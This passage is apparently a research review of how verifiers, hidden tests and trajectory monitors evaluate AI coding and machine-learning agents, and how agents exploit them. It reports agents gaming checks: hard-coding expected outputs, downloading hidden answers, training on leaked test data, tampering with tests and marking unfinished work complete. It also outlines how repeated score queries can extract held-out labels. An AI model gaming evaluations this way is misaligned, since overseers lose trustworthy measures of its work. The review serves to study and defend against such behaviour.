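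In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They estimated how much each verifier would improve a solver's accuracy if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Verifiers from other model families than the solver's helped most on average, but even among these, the benefit shrank as the solver's and verifier's own solutions became more similar.

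Lu and colleagues paired a verifier with the model that wrote the answer, while Pavlíček and colleagues compared a judge with a second stage that could overrule it. Model family may be a useful first guide when nothing else is known, but measured overlap on similar tasks is a better basis for choosing the next verifier. Both studies looked at single decisions, not at a search that selects for a verifier's mistakes.

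### Different procedures, partly different errors

Verifiers can also differ in how they check an answer. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small changes, each justified by a citation, a computation or the problem statement. Separate language-model judges check each change. On 185 expert questions, the system accepted 105 answers. For comparison, two judges that assessed whole answers, one based on Claude Opus and one on OpenAI's Codex, each accepted the 105 answers to which it assigned the highest confidence.

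Saldivar and Slivinski measured how much two methods' errors overlapped by dividing the number of errors both made by the number that at least one made. The overlap was 0.14 for Theoria and Opus, and 0.36 for Codex paired with either of them. At least one method accepted a wrong answer on 15 questions, but all three did so on only two of these.

The answering model got 30 questions wrong. If Theoria's eight errors in this analysis and Opus's eight had fallen at random among those 30, they would have shared about two, and they did share two. Each of the other pairs shared four errors, about twice the number expected by chance. Theoria's different procedure therefore gave it errors largely unrelated to Opus's, but its errors overlapped with Codex's as much as Opus's did.

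Saldivar and Slivinski conclude that combining methods could recover 87% of the errors, but only if one knows which method to trust on each question. A majority vote accepted 109 answers, of which 93.6% were correct, compared with 93.3% for Codex alone. Requiring all three methods to agree raised the share correct to 97.0%, but only 67 answers passed. Just two of these were wrong, but the number of correct answers accepted fell from between 96 and 98 to 65. Theoria alone had already declined 80 answers, 58 of them correct.

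In a test with planted errors, GPT-5.5 caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions when it checked answers step by step and 20 when it judged them whole. It did equally well with both procedures on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. Alternating between the procedures might therefore expose hidden assumptions, but it would offer less protection against mistakes that both tend to miss.

### The missing experiment

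No published experiment appears to compare rotating independent verifiers with keeping one verifier throughout a multi-step search. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, includes a simple form of rotation that picks a judge's prompt at random for each call, so that a model cannot adapt to one fixed prompt. In a search, however, picking a separate prompt for each candidate could favor the candidate that got the most lenient prompt. Using the same prompt to score all the candidates at a given step would avoid this.

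*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of this approach. Its system searches for better programs for scientific and engineering tasks in which a real evaluation can take hours or days. It uses faster evaluator programs to choose which candidates get a real evaluation. A language model writes new evaluators during the search, and the system refits and reweights them as real results arrive.

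Across five tasks, the system reached 99% of the final improvement achieved by a search without proxy evaluators, using 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average. The system searches further from a candidate only after a real evaluation, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of changing evaluators from the benefit of screening candidates with proxies and correcting those proxies with real results.

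A direct test could extend Gozel's search to coding tasks with 20 dependent steps, again with hidden tests as the measure of true quality. Researchers would first measure how much the errors of several verifiers overlap on separate tasks, then compare these arrangements with the same base policy:

- each verifier used alone throughout, to provide both an average and a best single verifier
- step-only rotation in random order
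- rotation with rechecking, in which the agent can return to an earlier step
- the mean score of all the verifiers at every step
- one verifier selecting while another only estimates the winner's quality
- no verifier

Each arrangement should have the same total budget for generating and checking candidates, since rechecking would otherwise benefit from extra computation. Half of the tasks should include a step that the agent cannot undo. The researchers would record final success and the gap between proxy score and true quality after each step. They would also record the longest run of overrated choices and the number of sound steps that a verifier rejected.

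If the blind-spot example is right, step-only rotation should shorten each series of overrated choices but increase the share of runs with at least one. It should do worst on tasks with an irreversible step. Detecting a ten-point difference in success would take about 190 independent tasks per arrangement, by the same calculation as for a pilot of candidate limits.

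## Scores hidden from the agent: Meta's machine-learning research agent

Every verifier in a rotation still guides the search, so the search can exploit each one for a while. With a held-out check, neither the agent nor its search uses the check before the final choice. Agents that write machine-learning programs are well suited to testing this countermeasure because developers can score a program's predictions on data with known answers and decide which answers the agent sees. Their searches also repeat selection over a day or more.

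### Searching over programs

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied agents that enter competitions from Kaggle, a platform where people compete to train the best model on a shared data set. Each candidate solution is a Python program that trains a model and writes out its predictions. The agent starts with a few drafts, then repeatedly picks a program, has a language model improve it, debug it or combine it with another, and adds the result to the pool.

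The verifier is the program's validation score, usually from five-fold cross-validation. The program divides the labeled data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the five results. At the end, the agent submits the program with the highest score.

Three search methods differed in how they picked the next program. Greedy search takes the one with the highest score, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also tries less-explored branches, and evolutionary search draws programs with probability proportional to their scores. Each run had one GPU for 24 hours.

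Toledo and colleagues measured true quality on 22 competitions from *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that awards agents medals as if they had competed against people. It uses Kaggle's private leaderboards because human entries sometimes overfit the public ones. With an earlier greedy agent called AIDE, the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising for 24 hours, while the actual rate leveled off and then fell slightly. The team's improved agents did better at first, but in 90-hour runs their medal rates eventually fell too, after about 50 hours for MCTS.

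### How much a better final choice could gain

To measure the loss, Toledo and colleagues let the search use the normally hidden test scores. When test scores guided every selection, the medal rate rose by 9.4 points with MCTS, 12.4 with evolutionary search, and 15.0 and 16.6 with two greedy agents. When test scores guided only the final choice, the medal rate still rose by 9 to 13 points. This recovered the whole loss for MCTS and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. The searches had therefore usually found a better program than the one they submitted.

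These gains are an upper limit, because the same test set both picked the winner and judged it, so luck inflates the winner's score.

Submitting the three programs with the highest validation scores and counting the best result added about 10 points. This also uses the test scores to pick the best of the three, so it only helps when a competition accepts several entries or the developers have another set of unused data.

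### Three data sets and an outside scorer

Many of the same researchers then built AIRA₂, an agent that keeps its scores honest by a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe it as follows:

1. Before the search, the system randomly divides the labeled data into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for final selection. Every program in every run uses this same division.
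2. The agent sees the labels of the training data only.
3. When the agent submits a program, the system runs it in a separate container and scores its predictions on the search data. The agent learns the score but never sees the labels.
4. When the search ends, the system submits the program that scores highest on the final-selection data.

Only the final-selection data are strictly held out. The agent cannot see the search data, but scores on those data determine which programs it develops further.

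AIRA₂ also uses soft selection. It ranks N programs by score and picks the program at rank r with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵. With ten programs, the best has a 45% chance of being picked and the second-best 27%. Eight language-model agents work in parallel, each with its own GPU, and can run and repair their code before submitting it.

### Thirty competitions over 72 hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA₂ with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 Kaggle competitions, three times each, for up to 72 hours. They measured its percentile rank among human entries, where 100 is first place and 0 is last. In the version without the protocol, the agents split the data and reported scores themselves. The last version kept the protocol but wrote every program from scratch and chose one of them at the end.

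| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| With the protocol, single choice at the end | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Without the protocol, performance stalled between 24 and 72 hours. The average fell by only half a point and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues also call this a degradation. The full system gained 4.2 points over the same period.

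The paper's text gives the protocol's benefit as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the averages in its table imply 15.0 and 19.7. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but uneven numbers of runs may be the cause. The full system's medal rates fit 90 runs, three for each of the 30 competitions, while the rates without the protocol fit 101. If some competitions had extra runs, averaging over runs would give a different result from averaging over competitions. Both sets of figures show a large benefit that grows with time. At 72 hours, the difference in the table is about three and a half standard errors.

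The single-choice version helps to separate the effect of repeated selection from the effect of score quality. At 72 hours, repeated selection with hidden scores was 10.8 points above a single choice made with hidden scores, while repeated selection with self-reported scores was 8.9 points below it. The 8.9-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, but it suggests that an unreliable verifier can cancel the whole benefit of a long search.

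### Which part of the protocol helped

Hambardzumyan and colleagues got only marginally different results when they chose the final program on the search data instead of on unused data, and those results kept improving throughout the run. One reason may be that the search data were large enough to limit lucky scores. With 5,000 examples and programs that are right 80% of the time, the best of 300 equally good programs would score at most about 1.6 percentage points too high on average. The excess would be smaller if the programs mostly failed on the same examples.

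Most of the gain must therefore come from the fixed division, the outside scoring and the hidden labels. The experiment removed all three together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

A fixed division makes comparisons fairer. Suppose two programs, each right on 80% of cases, are tested on 1,000 cases each. If the tests use separate random samples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If both programs are tested on the same sample, and one is right and the other wrong on 10% of cases, the standard error is 1.0 point, because an easy or hard sample affects both scores.

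Outside scoring prevents a worse failure, in which a bug gives a program a perfect score. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, an agent's program stored the true outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function then reported an error of exactly zero, whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on this score keeps the program as its best candidate indefinitely, and later programs based on it may inherit the faulty code.

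A longer search is more likely to find such a bug, as with any rare fault that gets the top score. This is one way performance could stall as a run gets longer.

The small effect of unused data in AIRA₂ is compatible with Toledo and colleagues' finding that the final choice caused most of the loss. Toledo and colleagues replaced the agent's own noisy and buggy scores with test scores. In AIRA₂, both sets of scores available for the final choice are reliable, and they differ only in whether the search has used them before. For the final choice, a score's reliability therefore matters more than whether the search has already used it.

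Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorized data, caused the decline that earlier studies had called overfitting. Their results support this for runs of up to 72 hours. They add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computation.

### What withholding the data costs

The protocol withholds 20% of the labeled data from training, and AIRA₂ does not retrain the winning program with it included. If a model's error falls as the inverse square root of the number of training examples, training on 80% of them raises the error by about 12%. Retraining on all the labeled data would avoid this increase, but the retrained model would then go unchecked before submission.

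AIRA₂ scored 71.8 at 24 hours despite having less training data, compared with 69.9 for the best competing agent that used the same language model. That agent could train on all the labeled data but had only two GPUs, while AIRA₂ had eight. With one GPU, AIRA₂ scored 56.8, so its narrow lead depended on the extra computation.

Splitting the data also makes scores noisy when the data set is small. With only 1,000 labeled examples, the search set has 100, and the score of a program that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Cross-validation would use all 1,000 for scoring. A person also has to split the data for each task, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect agents to do this themselves in future.

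### Answers the agent can find elsewhere

Hidden labels give no protection if the agent can download them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA₂ on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, and the agent beat the best published result on 11. They then read every solution's code and found problems in five of the 11.

On a task of answering questions about financial reports, one run downloaded the original data set and built a lookup table from its test answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. On a language task, the agent trained on a public file that contained the test set. The other three cases were less clear-cut. In one, the agent used a coding model whose training data probably included the benchmark.

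Most of the six clean successes were on tasks that required training a model from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules. Every winning solution that used data from outside the task got it over the internet, and the scoring protocol does not restrict internet access. Blocking downloads would stop the lookup table, but not a model that has already memorized the answers.

### Why a held-out set wears out

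An agent can gradually learn hidden labels from its scores, even with no outside source. Suppose 1,000 hidden labels are coin flips, so no program can predict new ones correctly more than half the time. An agent submits 400 sets of random guesses and receives an exact score for each. The best set scores about 54.7% by luck.

The agent can do much better by combining the scores. It reverses every set that scored below 50%, so that each set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than not. It then takes a majority vote of all the sets for each label. The small advantages add up, and the vote scores about 69% with 400 sets and about 79% with 1,000. It is still right only half the time on new labels.

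Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a method called Thresholdout that limits this leak. For each question about a model's performance, it works like this:

1. It calculates the score on the training data and the score on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training score. Random noise in the comparison helps to hide the exact held-out score.
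3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

In the coin-flip example, a random guess scores close to 50% on both sets, so the agent nearly always gets the training score back and learns almost nothing about the hidden labels. The size of the held-out set needed for the guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget. The agent can therefore ask many questions as long as the training score is accurate, and the held-out set becomes less reliable mainly through questions where the training score is inaccurate.

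An earlier paper by the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), proved that suitably noisy answers can remain reliable for many more adaptively chosen questions than exact averages. With n held-out examples, the number of questions can be exponential in n for noisy answers, but is roughly proportional to n for exact averages.

### How much validation information agents use

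A deliberate attack extracts far more information from the scores than ordinary research does. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) measured how much validation information agents need to find a good strategy. They tested agents, all based on Claude Opus, on eight data sets, including image recognition, language modeling and census data.

One agent tried programs and saw their validation scores. Each time it found a new best program, a second agent summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent received only this summary and the training data, and wrote its own program. In 38 of 41 cases, the third agent's program performed at most 5% worse than the original in relative terms. Without a summary, the third agent only matched the first agent's first attempt, so the summary carried useful information.

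With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can hold at most about 530 bits, while the validation sets contained at least 5,000 examples, so the strategies cannot have depended on memorizing most of the labels. But the formal guarantee is weak because it treats every possible 32-token string as equally likely. For 5,000 examples, it only limits the gap between validation and true accuracy to about 20 percentage points.

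In a second experiment, the agent learned only whether each new program beat the best one so far. On data it never used, it matched or slightly exceeded an agent that saw full scores on all eight data sets. This limited feedback also defeats the coin-flip attack, since only about six of the 400 random sets would beat all earlier ones.

One-bit feedback allows a tighter guarantee. If the agent submits at most T programs, the j-th improvement can arise from at most

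N = (T − 1)! / ((j − 1)! (T − j)!)

different sequences of answers. With n validation examples, the gap between validation and true accuracy is then at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the allowed chance of failure for that improvement. With 50 programs, 5,000 examples and a 5% total chance of failure spread over seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With 100 examples, the limit for the seventh would be 33 points, which is almost useless. A sharper version of the bound gave 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification data sets, and the measured gaps were between 0 and 1.9 points.

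Bertran and colleagues also provoked overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data. An agent working from a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 of these points and at six of the other 64. Summarizing and reproducing a winning program could therefore serve as a check on a search, although this requires training another model. However, the test used blatant cases, in which agents often trained on the validation examples, so it does not show how well the check would detect subtler overfitting.

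### Shortcuts that survive a random split

These guarantees assume that the validation data resemble the data on which the model will eventually work. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested agents on three artificial tasks that break this assumption or contain nothing to learn:

- **Repeated entities.** Many rows come from the same source, such as one customer, whose target values share a hidden offset. An agent can score well by averaging that customer's values in the training data. The held-out rows come from new customers, for whom no average exists.
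- **Near-duplicates.** Each row in the public test set has near-copies in the training data with the same target value. The held-out rows have none.
- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips, so any real gain over 50% comes from fitting the public labels.

The agents used a public test score to improve their programs. They could also read the public labels, although the instructions allowed them to use these only through the scoring program. Across seven agents, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% with repeated entities, 72.5% with near-duplicates and 16.3% with no signal.

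Results were clearly worse on the held-out data than on the public test. The table gives the median gap.

| Measure | Runs judged as hacking | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, first two tasks | 1.005 | 0.012 |
| Accuracy, no-signal task | 25.0 points | 0.5 points |

This match shows that the flagged gains mostly vanished on new data, but it doesn't independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because the judges saw the held-out scores.

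Warning the agents was a poor substitute for hiding the scores. A rule against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts lowered the hacking rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose 8.3 points. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. The agents had recognized the problem in most of the hacked runs, so ignorance was not the main cause. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and their rates may differ.

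AIRA₂'s protocol would not catch the first two shortcuts. It divides the data at random, so rows from the same customer, or copies of the same row, would end up in all three parts, and the shortcut would raise scores in both the search and the final check. The summary test would also miss these shortcuts, because "average each customer's past values" fits easily into 32 tokens and needs only the training data.

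Prasad and colleagues used their held-out split to measure hacking, not to choose among programs. To choose programs with such a split, a developer has to know in advance how real use will differ from the training data. For the customer task, the developer would keep all of each customer's data in the same part of the split. For a coding agent, the developer would use hidden tests that cover cases missing from the visible ones.

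## Held-out tests for coding agents

Developers can withhold scores from an agent that trains prediction models by setting aside part of the data. For ordinary software, they have to write hidden tests, which help only if they cover behavior that the visible tests miss.

### How a search comes to favor narrow programs

Suppose a coding agent must write a program that checks whether a web address belongs to a company's own site, and it can run ten visible tests. It samples eight programs. One handles addresses in general but has a bug and fails one test. Another handles only the forms of address that appear in the tests, and passes all ten. A search that selects programs by test score keeps the narrow program, and every later revision builds on it.

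Revision can also leave errors in behavior that the visible tests don't cover. The agent fixes the failures those tests reveal and stops when they all pass, so it gets no signal about other behavior. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that 5.6% to 18.8% of programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one set of 55 cases, all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's programs passed the visible tests immediately, so the revision stage changed nothing, although five of the programs failed the hidden tests.

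### Resampling until the tests pass

An agent can also sample complete programs until one passes and then submit it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this procedure on short Python functions in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024; appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026). They used each benchmark's original test suite as the verifier and a much larger suite to measure true quality.

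As in the earlier example, where an agent submits a random accepted candidate, more sampling cannot remove false passes (wrong programs that pass the tests). Stroebl and colleagues add that false passes become more common with each attempt, because the tasks still unsolved tend to be the hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classify 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of samples correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. In their model, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following results, as percentages of tasks.

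| Attempts allowed | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 71.4 | 28.0 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |

The third attempt adds 2.8 points of correct programs and 3.9 points of wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. In experiments with real samples, where a wrong program was counted as doing four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models tested.

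Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited sampling, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. These findings can both be true because weaker models produce more wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is wrong 60% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass. About 3% of the strong model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 13% of the weak model's.

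### Thirty systems built from scratch

Resampling stops once it accepts a program, but an agent that revises a large codebase for hours makes many such selections. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied such agents on 30 tasks, whose reference solutions range from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel.

For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check combinations of features. There are on average 59 visible and 93 hidden tests per task. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and each task has a reference solution that passes both sets of tests.

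Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, in about 2,000 runs. They combined these agents with three search methods:

- AIDE, the greedy agent from the Kaggle experiments, expands the program with the highest visible score.
- Autoresearch revises a single line of programs and keeps the best one so far.
- Linear also revises a single line but submits the last program.

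Visible pass rates were close to 100% in most settings, while hidden pass rates varied widely. Claude Code's hidden pass rate was 43 to 48 points below its visible one with all three search methods. AIDE gave Codex its highest hidden pass rate but gave OpenCode its largest gap between visible and hidden rates, so no method was reliably safer. Models with lower MMLU scores had larger gaps, although their visible pass rates nearly matched those of stronger models.

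The gap was also larger on larger tasks. It was at most 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and up to 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. This figure describes the worst runs rather than typical ones, and size predicts the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21).

The table shows visible and hidden pass rates for four individual programs, in per cent.

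| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler, genuine but incomplete | 53 | 43 |
| C compiler that stored expected outputs | 97 | 0 |
| Database with separately built features | 100 | 35 |
| C compiler written under human supervision | 97.8 | 83.3 |

The first two compilers came from the same AIDE search. The search produced the genuine compiler first but selected the later program, which compiled nothing, because it had the higher visible score. Running hidden tests before the final choice would have reversed it. However, Zhao and colleagues used their hidden tests only to measure programs, so they do not report how much such a check would improve the final choice on average.

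### Does the gap measure exploitation?

Zhao and colleagues interpret any positive gap as gaming of the visible tests, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. In the most common failure, as in the database in the table, features worked separately but did not share the information they needed to work together.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects that the measure counts honest failure as well as manipulation. Three scripted runs of an order-processing task each got a perfect visible score with only half the work done correctly, so the gap between score and correct work was the same in all three. One run contained ordinary mistakes, another marked unfinished work as complete, and the third removed unfinished work from the list. Kezendirane could tell the honest run from the other two only by undoing any manipulation and recalculating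 the visible score, which stayed perfect for the honest run and fell to half for the others.

A search exploits its tests, even if no one intended it, when it keeps choosing badly integrated programs for their visible scores. But held-out scores can also fall below visible scores without selection. If a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, with independent failures, it passes 95% of single-feature tests but only about 86% of tests that combine three features.

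The human-supervised compiler in the table shows that this is a practical problem. Its developers used a different test suite, so nobody had selected it for its score on the benchmark's visible tests, yet it had a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from tests that require a compiler to reject invalid programs, a requirement the developers' suite did not check. The hidden score was also somewhat inflated, because about half of the hidden tests came from the suite the compiler was built to pass.

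A gap that grows during a search would be better evidence of exploitation. Zhao and colleagues found that more steps did not reliably close the gap, and that it often widened in the worst runs. In an earlier version of the study, agents optimized small programs for graphics processors. The share of tasks with an improved visible score exceeded the share with an improved real score by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and 58 after 100. But the visible score measured only the small program's speed, while the real score measured the speed of a whole training run, so a genuine speedup to a minor part of that run could count as exploitation.

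A clearer test is whether selection lowers the hidden score, as it did for the C compiler, whose score fell from 43% to 0%. Researchers could check this across all runs by comparing each submitted program's hidden score with that of a random program from the same search.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models tasks on which only cheating can pass the tests, and stronger models generally cheated more. The smaller gaps of stronger models on Zhao and colleagues' tasks therefore do not imply that these models exploit tests less readily. The gaps are probably smaller because stronger models are better engineers, which makes an honest solution possible more often.

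### Honest bugs that fail and partial solutions that pass

In *EvilGenie*, first released in November 2025, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined how well hidden tests identify exploits. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each attempted 154 hard programming-contest problems and could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. They then reviewed the programs flagged by hidden tests, language-model judges or a check for edited test files.

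On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, nine programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The other five contained stored answers or methods that solved only some cases. Three other partial solutions passed all the hidden tests.

Language-model judges did better. They read the problem and the final program, but not the record of the run. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet model made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the sample contained only 12 confirmed exploits, and the researchers checked only some of the programs that no method had flagged. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges in another study did substantially worse on larger codebases.

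The four honest failures are false alarms if the tests are used to detect cheating, but a developer choosing a program to use would be right to reject one that is too slow or has a bug. The study therefore does not show that judges are better than hidden tests at choosing correct programs.

False passes harm both purposes, and ten tests do little to prevent them. A program that is right on 95% of inputs passes ten randomly chosen tests 60% of the time, but passes 100 only 0.6% of the time. Adding tests helps less if they come from the same narrow range. Gabor and colleagues attribute the three partial solutions that went undetected to a poor distribution of test cases.

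Hidden tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, were broken. Some tests enforced details that the instructions did not mention, so a search that used them to choose programs would favor an arbitrary way of writing the code. Other tests covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

### Hidden tests at each stage of a growing codebase

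A check at the end of a long project may come too late to repair an early fault. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests a codebase after each of 5 to 15 dependent requests. The agent starts each request from its own earlier code. New hidden tests then check the added behavior, and most suites also retest what worked before. In one task, an agent writes an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then upgrades it through successive versions of Lua.

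The benchmark has 69 tasks with 574 steps. Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps but completed only 18.5% of runs without failing a step. In one run, another model's page-layout program passed every public test but miscalculated the size of floating elements. The public suite had two tests of this feature, and the hidden suite had 22.

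Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. This suggests that faults accumulate, but there are two other explanations. Most suites retest earlier behavior, so one unrepaired fault can cause several steps in a row to fail. Tasks and models also differ in how often steps succeed. For example, if each step passed 80% of the time in 35% of runs and 6% of the time in the rest, the two rates would be 71% and 14%, even if no step affected the next. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that separating accumulated errors from difficulty requires also starting each step from a correct reference solution.

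*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested agents on chains of 20 requests from real Python projects. Agents received the same later request on human code that had passed hidden tests, on agent code that had passed them, and on agent code with an undetected mistake. They did almost as well on correct agent code as on human code, with a difference of at most 4 points. Requests failed about twice as often on faulty code as on correct code, even excluding failures inherited from earlier requests.

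The agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of whole chains. During a chain, they repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests when nobody told them about the failures. These results are stronger evidence that faults accumulate.

### What the agent loses when tests stay hidden

Hidden tests cannot guide repairs if the agent never learns their results. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) measured this effect on one task, in which an agent rebuilt an interactive data table as a reusable library for another web framework. In six runs without access to the 222 tests, the agent produced programs that passed 148 to 189 of them. In another 12 runs, the agent could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not read their code. It used the tests in 11 of these runs, and those 11 programs passed 221 or 222.

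The higher scores were sometimes misleading. In seven of those 11 runs, at least one of four main components worked only in a demonstration page, while the library version was missing or unused. This never happened in the six runs without the tests. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column-resizing code in one of the seven runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Hiding some of the tests would not have exposed the problem, because all of the tests ran against the demonstration page. A hidden check would have to use the library in a separate application.

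Zhao and colleagues also tried showing agents some tests that combine features. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 to 9 points for the database, a drop equal to about three of that task's 11 hidden tests. It rose by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Because the gap also depends on how hard the visible tests are, the hidden pass rate alone would show more directly whether the programs improved.

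In the resampling example, suppose hidden tests accept all correct programs and catch half of the wrong ones that pass the visible tests. If developers use them once, on the program chosen after unlimited attempts, wrong submissions fall from 28.4% to 14.2% of tasks and correct ones stay at 71.6%. If the agent instead keeps sampling until a program passes both suites, correct submissions rise to 79.8% and wrong ones to 20.2%, compared with the single check. The single check suits software in which a bug is worse than no program.

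A compromise is to tell the agent only whether its code passed at each stage. Cuadron and Gupta told agents that verification had failed and allowed one repair before the next request. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Repaired mistakes no longer harmed later requests. But the share of chains where a change broke a previously passing test rose by 3 to 9 points.

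With only this message, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test. But naming the test reveals more of the hidden suite, so the agent may write code for that test alone. Developers who give either kind of feedback need other, unused tests to judge the finished program.

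## Reviewing the whole trajectory for exploits

Whole-trajectory review checks the full record of a run, including the files the agent opened and the websites it contacted, for shortcuts that hidden tests miss. Hidden tests examine only the finished program, so an answer copied from a leaked solution passes them as any correct answer would.

### A shortcut that the result conceals

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes two runs of a task in which an agent must identify which billing records belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent wrote a program that matched the records. In the other, it found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs received the same reward, because comparing a submission with the correct answers cannot show how the agent obtained it.

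Scoring single steps may miss the shortcut too. Downloading a file and reformatting a table are ordinary actions. They amount to copying only because of what the file contained and where its contents ended up. In the 314 runs that Zheng and colleagues labeled as containing exploits, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through and the median first success came at 76%. The agents usually did legitimate work before that, so a reviewer has to read more than the beginning and the end.

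A reviewer also has to decide which actions are acceptable, and this is often less clear than whether a task succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automatic verifiers agreed less closely with human labels on how an agent had worked than on the outcome.

Developers can use a review to discard suspicious runs, to choose the best of several finished runs, or to correct a model's rewards during training. Discarding or choosing runs does not change the base policy, but correcting rewards changes what it proposes in later runs. None of these uses can stop the verifier from giving a wrong reward during the run under review. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) points out that a verifier that chooses among completed coding runs cannot guide the actions within them.

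### Correcting rewards during training

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports a large effect from correcting rewards. The team used reinforcement learning to train a coding model, Qwen-Turbo, to fix problems in real software projects, with test results as the reward. The team removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it, but the model still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of the training runs analyzed. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Runs in which the model tampered with the tests or the evaluation setup passed less often than average, perhaps because it tampered mostly on tasks it was already failing.

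The team then added a monitor, which works as follows:

1. It logs each run's commands, network access, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final code change.
2. It compares the log with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix or opening a page that shows it.
3. If a pattern matches, a penalty lowers the reward for the shortcut.
4. After each training interval, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new runs, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds recurring shortcuts to the list.

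The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. The figures are percentages of runs, averaged over three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

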